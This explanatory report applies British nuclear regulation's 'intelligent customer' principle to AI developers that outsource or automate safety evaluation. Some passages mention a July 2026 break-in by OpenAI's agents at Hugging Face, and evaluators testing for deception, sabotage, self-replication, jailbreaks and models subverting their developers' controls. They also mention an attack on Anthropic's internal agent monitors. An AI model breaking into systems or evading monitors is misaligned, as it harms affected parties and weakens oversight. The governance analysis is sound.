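# Keeping enough in-house expertise when AI developers outsource or automate safety work

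## The intelligent customer in nuclear regulation

An intelligent customer is an organisation that buys in work and still knows enough to judge it. The phrase comes from British nuclear regulation. A company that runs a nuclear site may hire contractors to design equipment, inspect it or write the analysis that shows it to be safe, but the company must keep its own staff who can recognise when the site needs such work, specify what it should contain and judge the result. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses and inspects nuclear sites in the United Kingdom, expects every company that holds a site licence (the licensee) to be an intelligent customer for the safety work that others do on its behalf.

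Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a comparable problem. They run evaluations, which test what a model can do (such as whether it could help someone break into a computer network) and how it tends to behave. They also do alignment work, which is research and training meant to make a model act as its developers intend. A developer can give this work to its own staff, pay an outside organisation to do it, or have AI systems do it. ONR wrote its guidance only for nuclear sites, so applying it to AI developers is an inference by analogy, which depends on an accurate account of the nuclear rules.

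### The definition and its five functions

ONR's guide for its inspectors, *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (NS-TAST-GD-049, 2024), defines the intelligent customer as a capability of the whole organisation, made up of five functions.

The licensee must first "understand where and when work is needed", because it cannot commission work if it has not noticed the need. It must then specify what the contractor has to do and set suitable standards, such as which engineering code to follow and how wide a safety margin is enough. Setting standards takes a different kind of knowledge, since a specification can list every calculation without settling these questions. The licensee supervises and controls the work while it is under way, then must "review, evaluate and accept" the result. ONR wants acceptance to be a formal step in which the intelligent customer confirms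 that the work is complete and matches the technical specification.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear agency of the United Nations system, defines the term more narrowly. Its definition, which ONR quotes alongside its own, describes an organisation or individual able to set the "scope and standard" of what it is buying and to judge afterwards whether the delivery meets those requirements. This leaves out recognising the need for work and supervising it. Supervision matters when faults do not show in the finished product. A buyer can measure a valve on delivery, but a calculation based on a wrong input may look exactly like a sound one, and someone who followed the work is more likely to catch the error.

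The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety generally, uses even looser wording. Under HSE's *Intelligent customer capability*, an organisation needs a "clear understanding and knowledge of the product or service being supplied", to an extent that fits the hazard and the organisation's size. ONR's version is the most useful for checking a real organisation, because an inspector can ask for evidence on each function separately.

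### Core safety capability, design authority and nuclear baseline

ONR has further terms for how the people who perform these functions fit into the licensee's organisation. The broadest is the nuclear baseline, the licensee's record of the posts, roles and competences it needs to manage nuclear safety. Part of the baseline is the core safety capability, which is the knowledge, experience and resources that the licensee should keep in-house to stay in control of safety at all times. This includes operational and managerial people as well as technical ones. The intelligent customer function and the design authority are both part of the core safety capability.

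The design authority is the part of the licensee that knows the plant's design and why it is safe. ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025) lists the minimum knowledge it should have, including "a detailed understanding of why the design is as it is" and knowledge of the research behind the design, the design's limits and the calculations that show it to be adequate. The design authority must be independent of the people who operate the plant and have a reporting line to the licensee's board. It has the authority to approve or reject design changes, whereas an intelligent customer decides whether bought-in work is fit to rely on.

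The two roles overlap when an outside firm, often the one that designed the plant, knows parts of it best. ONR lets a licensee assign detailed knowledge of particular systems to such a firm, which it calls a Responsible Designer. The design authority must then act as intelligent customer for the Responsible Designer's work, and it cannot delegate overall responsibility for the design. One reason is that a change to one system can affect the others, and the licensee needs to understand the whole design well enough to see the effect.

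ONR considers direct employment of competent staff generally the most secure source of core safety capability. It also accepts selected embedded contractors, individuals whom the licensee trains and manages much as it does its employees, and people on secondment from a parent company. The parent company must not be able to take secondees back, singly or as a group, unless the licensee has arrangements to maintain the capability. A Responsible Designer never counts towards the core safety capability, however long the relationship lasts.

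The licensee records in the baseline which posts have an intelligent customer role, what competences those posts require, and how the design authority is structured. Inspectors can use this record to check whether the licensee has enough of the right people now, and the licensee can use it to assess any later reorganisation. In its inspection guide *LC 36*, ONR warns that "the mere occupation of posts is not sufficient", because the people in those posts must realistically be able to do the job. ONR also finds intelligent customer roles outside engineering, in procurement, IT management and training, and it treats the board of directors as the ultimate intelligent customer for everything that others do on the licensee's behalf.

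### Seven principles for using contractors

NS-TAST-GD-049 rests on seven principles. In shortened form:

1. The licensee should maintain a core safety capability that lets it control and oversee nuclear safety.
2. The licensee shall retain accountability, control and oversight for the nuclear safety of all its business, including contractors' work.
3. A company policy should guide the choice between in-house work and contractors, and should take account of what the choice means for nuclear safety.
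4. The licensee should maintain an intelligent customer capability, on the nuclear baseline, for all contracted work that may affect nuclear safety.
5. The licensee should give work that matters for nuclear safety only to competent contractors with adequate resources and a sound management system.
6. The licensee should make sure that contractors' staff understand the safety significance of their work, and should coordinate with them well.
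7. The licensee shall have adequate arrangements to ensure that the work reaches the required safety and quality in practice.

Only the second and the seventh use "shall". ONR lets a licensee weigh commercial considerations when deciding whether to do work in-house or contract it out, so long as they do not override safety. It also recognises that an established company may have come to rely more heavily on contractors without a coherent policy, and it expects such a company to produce evidence that this has not harmed safety. Under what ONR calls a graded approach, a licensee oversees most closely the work with the most nuclear safety significance, and it may ease its supervision of a contractor whose safety management and quality assurance it has assessed and found adequate.

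Sources differ on whether anyone in a supply chain other than the licensee can be an intelligent customer. ONR's supply chain guidance reserves the role for the licensee. *The Intelligent Customer*, Jones's Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission paper about small modular reactors, also allows a contractor to be one when it buys from its own subcontractors. Jones adds the term "intelligent contractor" for a supplier that understands its customer's technical and quality requirements. The disagreement is partly about words, since both leave responsibility with the licensee. ONR's narrower usage has the advantage of making it harder for a licensee to claim that its main contractor does the judging for it.

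### A safety case written by a contractor

ONR illustrates the capability with a safety case that a contractor prepares. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a plant or operation is safe enough. British licensees need one for any operation that may affect safety. Suppose a licensee wants to replace a coolant pump with a different model but has no analysts free to do the safety work.

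The first function starts before anyone drafts a contract. Staff have to recognise that the existing safety case doesn't cover the new pump, and that they need outside help to show that the pump is safe. They then write the specification, which sets out, for example, which faults the contractor must analyse and which parts of the existing case the new analysis must connect with. An inspector may ask the licensee to explain how it arrived at that specification, so one that the contractor drafted and the licensee signed would be hard to defend.

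The licensee sets the standards for the work by deciding which methods are appropriate and what margin is sufficient. It also assesses the technical quality of the bids and must be able to explain why its chosen contractor suits the particular task. ONR wants the contractor's staff to be as well qualified and experienced as the licensee's staff would have to be in the same role.

During the work, the licensee checks that the contractor follows the method and uses the correct data and assumptions. Both checks are needed because a contractor could apply an excellent method to flow rates that belong to the old pump, an error that someone who knows the plant is most likely to notice. The licensee also has to watch whether the contractor's work creates a risk to nuclear safety.

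To review the analysis, the licensee needs to read the final document, understand the limitations of the work and what they imply for the rest of its safety case, question and challenge the contractor, and show that it did so in practice. It accepts the work only after this review. The design authority approves or rejects the pump. When the regulator examines the argument, the licensee should be able to lead the presentation. ONR does not insist that the licensee could have carried out the detailed analysis, but if the contractor has to answer every hard question, the inspector has good reason to doubt that the licensee understood what it accepted.

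### Licence Condition 36 and the duty behind it

According to LexisNexis' *Intelligent Customer meaning*, "intelligent customer" is a descriptive term from regulatory guidance that neither legislation nor case law defines. A licensee's legally binding requirements are the conditions that the regulator attaches to its site licence under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. Licence Condition 36, on organisational capability, is the most relevant to keeping expertise in-house.

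The condition requires the licensee to "provide and maintain adequate financial and human resources" for the safe operation of the site, and to control "any change to its organisational structure or resources which may affect safety". It also covers how the licensee classifies changes and justifies them in writing. ONR can require the licensee to submit parts of these arrangements for approval, after which the licensee may not alter them without ONR's agreement. ONR can also halt a change, which the licensee may then resume only with ONR's consent. The condition does not mention contractors, but ONR interprets it to mean that a licensee that uses them has adequate human resources only if it retains enough in-house expertise to be an intelligent customer for their work. The condition covers the whole company, so it applies to cuts at corporate headquarters as well as at the reactor.

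The condition rests on the rule that a licensee cannot delegate its responsibility for safety. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, explained this rule in a 1999 audit of British Energy, the company that had taken over Britain's more modern reactors at privatisation. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2000), an American group opposed to nuclear power, later filed a copy with the US regulator. The audit starts from the 1965 Act, which makes a licensee pay, up to set limits and regardless of fault, for injury or damage from a nuclear occurrence connected with its site. The licensee cannot legally transfer that liability, so it must be able to show that it controls what happens on the site through its own staff. Contractors may still do much of the work, but a licensee that cannot judge what they supply lacks the control the Act requires.

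The inspectors looked for enough competence and knowledge in a licensee to understand the plant's safety features and to set and interpret safety standards. They distinguished this from being good at contracts, since a licensee might negotiate hard and hold suppliers to their deadlines and still lack that capability.

### Where the term came from

Before privatisation, most operators of British nuclear plants were government-owned and had considerable technical resources of their own, so there was less reason to ask how few in-house staff a licensee needed. In 1994 the inspectorate set out general principles on a licensee's own expertise in *Notes for Applicants*. British Energy and its reactors moved into the private sector in 1996, and its two subsidiaries, both licensees, cut staff and relied more on contractors.

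In an appendix to the 1999 audit, the inspectors listed five publications that discussed the intelligent customer in some form. The earliest was an HSE report of May 1996 on the restructuring and privatisation of the industry. Another was a 1998 safety audit of Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. The first item in that audit's terms of reference was the effects of "contractorisation", meaning the transfer of work to contractors (Hansard, 1998). Business Insurance's *Dounreay safety deficient* (1998) reported the main finding that four years of organisational change had weakened the site's management and technical resources and left it overly dependent on contractors, as it lost experienced staff and shifted towards contract workers.

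The idea went by several names at the time, including "informed customer" and "informed client", and the inspectors recorded that they had chosen "intelligent customer". The idea was not yet widespread. At the larger of British Energy's two licensees, the inspectors found only one manager who had anything formal in writing about the role. Licence Condition 36 was introduced between their visits in the spring of 1999 and the publication of their report, which went online in late January 2000.

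Jones credits ONR with coining the term, but the audit suggests that ONR adopted it, and at an earlier date. The inspectorate, which TÜV UK (2022) identifies as the body that is now ONR, was already using the phrase in 1999 and presented it as a choice from existing terminology.

By 2011 the idea had reached the international agencies, but ONR and Jones cite different documents from that year for the IAEA's definition. ONR's reference leads to a report by the Nuclear Energy Agency, an arm of the OECD, about how regulators should assess a licensee's oversight of contractors. Jones cites the IAEA's *Workforce Planning for New Nuclear Power Programmes*, which seems the more likely source. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association asks for much the same capability without using the term "intelligent customer". It says licensees should have enough competent staff in house to specify,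 set standards for, manage and evaluate contractors' safety work. ONR warns inspectors not to treat the term as equivalent to the construction industry's "intelligent client", which concerns how an organisation procures and runs whole projects and programmes.

### How far the guidance reaches

ONR's licence conditions bind nuclear site licensees, and its guides advise inspectors on how to judge those licensees. Neither puts any duty on AI developers. The intelligent customer concept also developed under a regulator with strong legal powers. The regulator examines an organisation before granting it a licence, can stop a reorganisation, and can treat a breach of a licence condition as a criminal offence. Adopting the five functions as a management practice does not place an AI developer under a regulator with such powers.

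The analogy is fairly close for work by an outside evaluator. The evaluator's role is roughly that of the contractor, and the developer, which decides whether to release the model, has the role of the licensee. We can ask the same questions about an evaluation as about a safety case, including who saw the need for it, who wrote the specification, who chose the standards, who followed the work and who accepted it.

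Safety work by AI systems fits the nuclear guidance less well. ONR defines a contractor as an organisation or individual that provides a product or service under a commercial contract, and an embedded contractor is a person who goes through the licensee's induction and competence checks. A model that a developer runs to test another model is neither. In the audit that the Nuclear Information and Resource Service filed, the inspectors held that records can store information, but the knowledge to interpret it and apply it to new situations "resides solely in suitably qualified and experienced staff". They were writing about filing systems in 1999, so their remark does not settle what a present-day AI system can know. Still, a developer that wants to count such a system towards its core safety capability will find no support in the nuclear guidance and would need other evidence.

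## Which safety work AI developers buy in or give to AI systems

A nuclear licensee describes the work of its outside suppliers in the nuclear baseline, because it cannot decide which experts to keep until it knows what others do for it. An AI developer that wanted to be an intelligent customer would begin by listing each piece of safety work, who provides it, what access and time the provider had, and whether the developer's own staff do the work too. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and their evaluators have published enough to fill in a good part of this list for outside organisations, but much less about the safety work that AI systems do.

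### Testing by outside organisations

Most outside evaluation in 2025 took place shortly before a model's release. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, used company documents and a survey to compare the arrangements for outside evaluation of that year's models in its AI Safety Index.

OpenAI named the most evaluators, nine for GPT-5:

- METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from frontier models, examined whether the model could automate AI research, replicate itself outside human control or commit sabotage.
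- Apollo Research looked for covert and deceptive behaviour.
- SecureBio tested for biological risks.
- Pattern Labs, a security company now named Irregular, simulated attacks on networks and had the model search for software vulnerabilities.
- Gray Swan and FAR.AI tried to get past the safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its restrictions.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, tested cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and the safeguards around them.
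- Microsoft's AI red team covered a wider range of harms, including psychosocial ones.

None of these organizations had continuous access for more than three weeks. The most access OpenAI gave evaluators was permission to query a version of the model that had no safety filters and had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The evaluators finished their tests only after OpenAI had deployed the model broadly inside the company.

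Anthropic gave UK AISI and Apollo Research early versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to test for misalignment, including whether the model could tell it was being evaluated. Google DeepMind pays outside testers but does not name them. The testers had up to five weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and chose their own methods. Google's staff then rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports. The institute found no mention of outside evaluation for Meta's Llama 4.

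Outside organisations also write tests that developers run themselves. SecureBio worked with Deloitte and Signature Science on virology tasks for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to *SecureBio*, an online entry about the organisation. In these tasks, the model must plan the acquisition of a complex pathogen from end to end. Competitors can also evaluate each other's models. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's public models, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reported.

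An inventory should record the purpose of each test as well as who ran it. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, distinguishes three purposes. In confirmation, an outsider checks the developer's own assessment, for example by rerunning its tests or reviewing its argument. In robustness testing, the outsider examines the same safety claims with different methods. Supplementation provides expertise or capacity that the developer lacks. The Forum holds that outside assessment complements internal safety processes and does not replace them. That is easy to accept for the first two purposes, which presuppose that the developer has done its own assessment, but supplementation is closer to what ONR means by contracted work. The intelligent customer requirement applies most directly here, because a developer without virologists,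 for example, may be unable to tell whether a supplier's virology test is hard enough.

In 2026 the outside work extended beyond models to the companies' internal controls and reasoning. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring the AI agents it uses internally, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR also reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage and of automated research, and evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. It accepts no payment for risk assessments, although developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

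### Embedded evaluators

Tests on a finished model come too late for problems that arise during training or while a company uses the model internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as an incident that such tests could not have caught. Apollo proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic expects such evaluators to follow models through training, speak directly to staff and check that the company keeps its safety commitments (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026).

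On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host embedded evaluators. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessment.

Anthropic named its first partner on 18 September. Faculty, the consultancy Accenture's specialist AI business, will evaluate models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work but wants pooled or government funding in the long term. On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the developers they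 assess. Accenture seems not to meet that condition, since it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out.

METR's arrangement is the closest to the original pledge. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

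Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. SecureBio has the lowest, which limits evaluators to a narrow investigation and requires them to get approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI began by publishing its own terms. On 22 September it set out four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported. It named four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

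- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists what they will examine: whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.
- METR will search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (reinforcement learning is training by reward), including failures that the company's own tests missed. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on an assessment of OpenAI's monitors.
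- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations for six weeks from early December.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on each request for further access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will report which requests OpenAI refused and give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish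 it independently.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that a company with this much say over people, access and staff interviews is not under independent investigation. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without compulsion, but judged that the programme falls short of Altman's September promise. Transluce's description of its access supports that judgement. Both companies' programmes are very new. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, and Anthropic says its arrangements other than METR's are at an early stage.

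### Safety work by AI systems

AI systems do at least five kinds of work relevant to safety. They write code, including the software that runs evaluations. They grade evaluations by marking another model's answers against a list of criteria. In automated audits, a model holds long conversations with the model under test and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Monitoring models read the records of what AI agents do inside the company and flag suspicious actions for people to examine. AI systems also do alignment research, for instance by running experiments that a researcher has proposed.

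Developers have published few numbers on any of these taken singly. The best-known figures measure coding and research as a whole:

| Company and publication | Figure | Definition | Share that is safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) | Claude wrote over 80% of merged code in May 2026 | Code that entered the company's codebase, by author | Unknown: the figure covers all code |
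| Anthropic, post on measuring the pace of AI development (September 2026) | Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Work at a level the company labels AL4, under human supervision | Unknown: the figure covers all AI research and development |
| OpenAI, *Research acceleration* (September 2026) | The company has reached its "automated research intern" | A system that does well-defined research tasks worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time, under human direction | Unknown: the milestone concerns research in general |

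All three are the companies' own measurements, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude leads. They also measure different things. A model can write most of a program after an engineer has decided what the program should do, so the share of code it writes is weak evidence of who controls the work. The 26% figure comes closer to measuring control, but it depends on where Anthropic draws the line between leading and assisting. OpenAI's milestone is a level of ability, not a share of the work. Help Net Security reported in September that people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

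In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a survey of how its staff use its models as part of its argument about the risks of automated research. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also noted that the argument relied heavily on internal evaluations and monitoring that Anthropic had not published. This review came before the 26% figure, but it is a reason to want the method behind that figure as well as the percentage.

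None of these figures separates safety work from other work, which is the more serious gap for an intelligent customer. If Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, it could be grading nearly all of the safety evaluations or hardly any. To find out how much safety work AI systems do, a developer would have to count by task. It could list every evaluation, monitor and review that a release decision depends on, and record which AI system takes part, who set the question and who reads the result.

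That count should include the AI systems that outside evaluators use, as well as the evaluators themselves. Three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face break-in, with six days on site in total. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers.

### Three categories of service provider

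The British nuclear industry's categories for service providers could also be used to sort the safety work that AI developers outsource or automate. *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's good practice guide for licensees, divides providers into three categories according to how continuously the licensee needs them and whether it controls what they do.

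Category 1 providers fill long-term roles that are always needed for safe operation. They take the place of the licensee's own staff and are in practice part of its organisation. The licensee therefore includes them in its nuclear baseline and clearly identifies the roles that contractors fill.

Category 2 providers do specific tasks that the site does not need continuously, such as maintaining a crane or writing safety cases when the workload is unusually high. They are not included in the baseline, but the licensee must be an intelligent customer for their work.

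Category 3 covers bodies the licensee does not directly control, such as the emergency services, local authorities and regulators. The baseline excludes these bodies too.

For the first two categories, the licensee needs an intelligent customer and formal arrangements that identify the work and its requirements. The guide also advises licensees to keep reviewing the ratio of employees to outside staff, so that they can still understand their own safety cases.

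No AI developer is known to use these categories. Applied to the inventory by inference, they give the following result:

| Provider and work | Nearest category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan and FAR.AI testing a model before release | 2 | A specific task with an end date |
| SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science writing tests for Anthropic | 2 | A specific product, although the developer may go on relying on it |
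| Google DeepMind's unnamed paid testers | 2 | A specific task for payment |
| Apollo Research, METR and Transluce in OpenAI's pilots | 2 | Fixed scope, even though the work happens inside the company |
| Accenture at Anthropic | 2, possibly becoming 1 | Specific assessments now, with investment planned over five years |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | 2, possibly becoming 1 | A pilot, but monitoring training runs is a continuing need |
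| METR embedded at Anthropic | Unclear | Access like that of staff, but a duty to judge the company independently |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Between 2 and 3 | Government bodies that do the work of a specialist tester |
| AI systems that write code, grade evaluations or monitor agents | 1 by function | Continuous use in work that staff would otherwise do |

Goodfire's arrangement is the embedded one that most resembles contracting. Mowshowitz thought it looked much like contract work for OpenAI. A company that comes to depend on an outside firm to watch its training runs has given that firm a standing role, whatever the arrangement is called.

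### Where the categories do not fit

A developer does not choose a government institute's staff or set its priorities, which suggests Category 3. But the regulators and emergency services in that category have powers and duties whether or not a site wants them, whereas UK AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer lets it. The work itself also resembles a Category 2 task. The category matters because the guide requires an intelligent customer for Category 2 but not for Category 3. A developer that cites an institute's findings as a reason to release a model needs someone who can tell what the institute tested and how far the result applies, so it is safer to treat the findings like bought-in work, even without a contract.

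"Embedded" means nearly opposite things in the nuclear industry and in AI. An embedded contractor works for the nuclear licensee and can count towards its core safety capability. An embedded evaluator also has a desk and a login at the AI company, but is there to report on it independently. ONR expects licensees to supervise contractors closely, but such supervision would compromise an evaluator's independence. Anthropic could hardly count METR's six employees among its own experts and also present their report as an outside judgement. It needs its own staff to answer the evaluators' questions and act on their findings.

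AI systems fit the scheme least well. A model that grades every evaluation or monitors every internal agent fills a role that the developer needs continuously, which is the guide's test for Category 1. But the other Category 1 arrangements are designed for people whose qualifications, training and experience the licensee can check, and a model has no such professional record. The developer can also run a thousand copies of a model and replace them all with a new version the next day, so the ratio of employees to outside staff no longer shows how much of the work is automated.

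A developer could still borrow the guide's rule that the baseline must show which roles contractors fill. It would record each safety role that an AI system carries out, the model version, and the employee who decides whether to rely on the output. That employee would hold the intelligent customer post, and the record would list the AI system as something they must understand and supervise.

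## How much expertise the developer has to keep

Once a developer has named an employee to answer for each piece of outsourced or automated safety work, it has to decide how much that employee must know. ONR expects a licensee to be able to understand the limits of a contractor's safety case, challenge it and present it, as in the coolant pump example, even if the licensee could not have done the analysis itself.

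A licensee has to judge, for each function it contracts out, how deep its own knowledge should go and how many competent people that takes. ONR expects more of the design authority, which should be able to reproduce the design calculations if needed. But ONR accepts in a footnote that a licensee will normally get this ability through a close contract with the Responsible Designer, whose work the licensee oversees.

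Suppose an outside evaluator reports that a new model deceived its users in 2 of 1,000 test conversations. Under the standard for bought-in work, an employee of the developer would have to understand the tests' limits. For example, if the evaluator ran the model without the web access that customers will have, the employee should recognize that the figure may not hold after release and be able to explain this to outsiders without the evaluator's help. Under the design authority's standard, the developer would also need someone who could rerun the tests and reproduce the figure.

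The lower standard is cheaper to meet, but it assumes that people can judge work they could not do.

### Judging work without doing it

In *Expertise Revisited I*, the sociologists of science Collins and Evans (2015) distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a specialist's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about it as specialists do. They argue that someone can acquire interactional expertise through long immersion in specialists' conversation, without practising, and that the resulting understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements. In their view, managers of technical projects depend heavily on interactional expertise, and peer review would be impossible without it.

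Their main example is Collins himself, who spent years among physicists building detectors for gravitational waves. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already brought noise down to the level LIGO required, so the 4-kilometre detectors would reach their target sensitivity through their extra length. Collins asked whether the prototype had run with power recycling, which the large detectors would need to get enough light. It had not, and Barish agreed that power recycling could add noise of its own, though he considered this an engineering problem rather than a fundamental one.

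Collins was not a physicist, but he found a condition that the prototype had not tested, basing his case on the arguments of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist. An intelligent customer asks the same kind of question when it checks whether an evaluator tested the version of a model that the developer will release. A customer with no practitioner to consult might not know what to ask.

Interactional expertise is also slow to acquire. After nearly a decade of immersion, Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in a question-and-answer test that excluded mathematical questions. Collins and Evans suspect that the skill fades without regular contact with people who do the work. They add that a clear explanation of a science can make readers feel they understand it when they do not. Anyone who knows an evaluation only through the evaluator's well-written report runs that risk.

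*Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of Collins and Evans's 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, takes the opposite side on peer review. The reviewer would rather have a physicist from another field referee a technical paper on gravitational waves than a sociologist who could pass the test, because the physicist has worked with data, instruments and mathematics, a background Collins and Evans call "referred expertise". *On interactional expertise*, a philosophical critique, objects that Collins's category of interactional expertise risks treating journalists, activists and some science administrators as equals in knowledge.

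The theory is least settled on managers of technical projects, the role closest to an intelligent customer. Collins and Evans leave open whether these managers judge by interactional or referred expertise. *Expertise revisited II*, the second half of their paper, counts peer reviewers as mainly interactional experts who clearly contribute to technical work, but treats managers as a more complicated case.

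None of this evidence measures how often people with each kind of expertise catch a mistake. The test shows that someone can sound like a specialist, and the reviewer offers an opinion about refereeing. A cautious developer would therefore appoint people who have built some kind of evaluation, even if not the kind they are buying, and keep them in regular contact with people who build the other kinds.

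### Whether checking is easier than producing

Another argument for a small in-house team is that work can be easier to check than to produce. A proof that took years to find may take only an afternoon to read, so a developer might expect to need far fewer people to check safety work than to produce it.

How far this holds depends on the task. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as writing code for an experiment, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether the result is right. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria. Some are still easy to check. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise, by which the paper means that human judgement on them is systematically flawed.

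The paper, whose authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, finds two such tasks especially important in alignment research. The first is judging how far results from substitutes, such as honesty tests, carry over to situations where a very capable model could do serious harm. Researchers have to rely on substitutes because nobody can safely put a model in such a situation and watch what it does. The second is combining many results into one estimate of risk, even though the results may share assumptions and methods. For example, if ten clean results all depend on the same grading model, they may provide little more evidence than one.

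Even well-defined work can be hard to check. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) describes AI agents that devised algorithms and tried to prove them correct. A panel of AI reviewers caught many bugs and reduced overclaiming, but it could not guarantee correctness, and verification remained the main bottleneck.

The developer also needs enough expertise to judge evaluations that find no problems. An employee can check a reported jailbreak by typing in the prompt, but if the evaluator reports that it found none, the employee has to judge how well it searched. Computer science has a similar asymmetry. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result by Yao (2025) that checking whether a model's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, meets a strict safety requirement is coNP-complete in some settings. For problems of this type, a counterexample is quick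 to check once found, but no known method can quickly confirm in every case that there is none. The result concerns the hardest cases, so it does not show that any particular evaluation is hard to check.

The view that judging safety work takes less skill than doing it is strongest for work that the judge can rerun, such as a reported jailbreak, a piece of test code with a clear specification, or a monitor's alert about one recorded action. The view that only practitioners can judge is stronger for designing a deception test, interpreting a clean result and weighing overlapping evidence. The outcome of these tasks depends on many small choices that a final report may not mention. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, which looks well defined but involves deciding which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what the model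 did.

But practitioners can be wrong together. Bowkis and colleagues note that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a supposed medium for light, without good evidence for it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes treating alignment results as provisional until other teams have tried to replicate and break them. So for the fuzzy tasks, a developer needs staff who do enough of the work themselves to challenge other people's conclusions, and it should still get a second opinion on theirs.

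### A make-or-buy policy

ONR expects a licensee to have a "make or buy" policy, owned by the board, for choosing between its own staff and contractors. The policy must cover both immediate and long-term effects on safety. Managers should be able to justify how much the company relies on contractors now and will rely on them in future, and inspectors look for evidence that managers use the policy in practice.

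For each piece of work, the policy has to settle several questions:

- Would contracting it out weaken the core safety capability?
- Would it create new safety risks, and who would manage them?
- What would happen if the supplier stopped providing the service?
- Could the company still make and carry out its own safety decisions?

ONR is most cautious when a licensee wants to contract out either the management of an activity or functions at the core of safe operation. By this reasoning, an AI developer that bought a set of virology questions would raise less concern than one that let the supplier decide which biological risks to test for.

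A developer can also give the work to an AI system. If the system replaces the people who used to do the work, the developer loses expertise just as it would by hiring a contractor, even though the system runs on the developer's own computers. The loss may be greater, because a contractor employs people who know the work and whom the developer can question or recruit. The policy should therefore treat employees, contractors and AI systems as three separate options instead of counting AI systems as "make".

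The independence of outside testers gives AI developers a reason to buy testing even when their own staff could do it, but it does not reduce how much those staff need to know.

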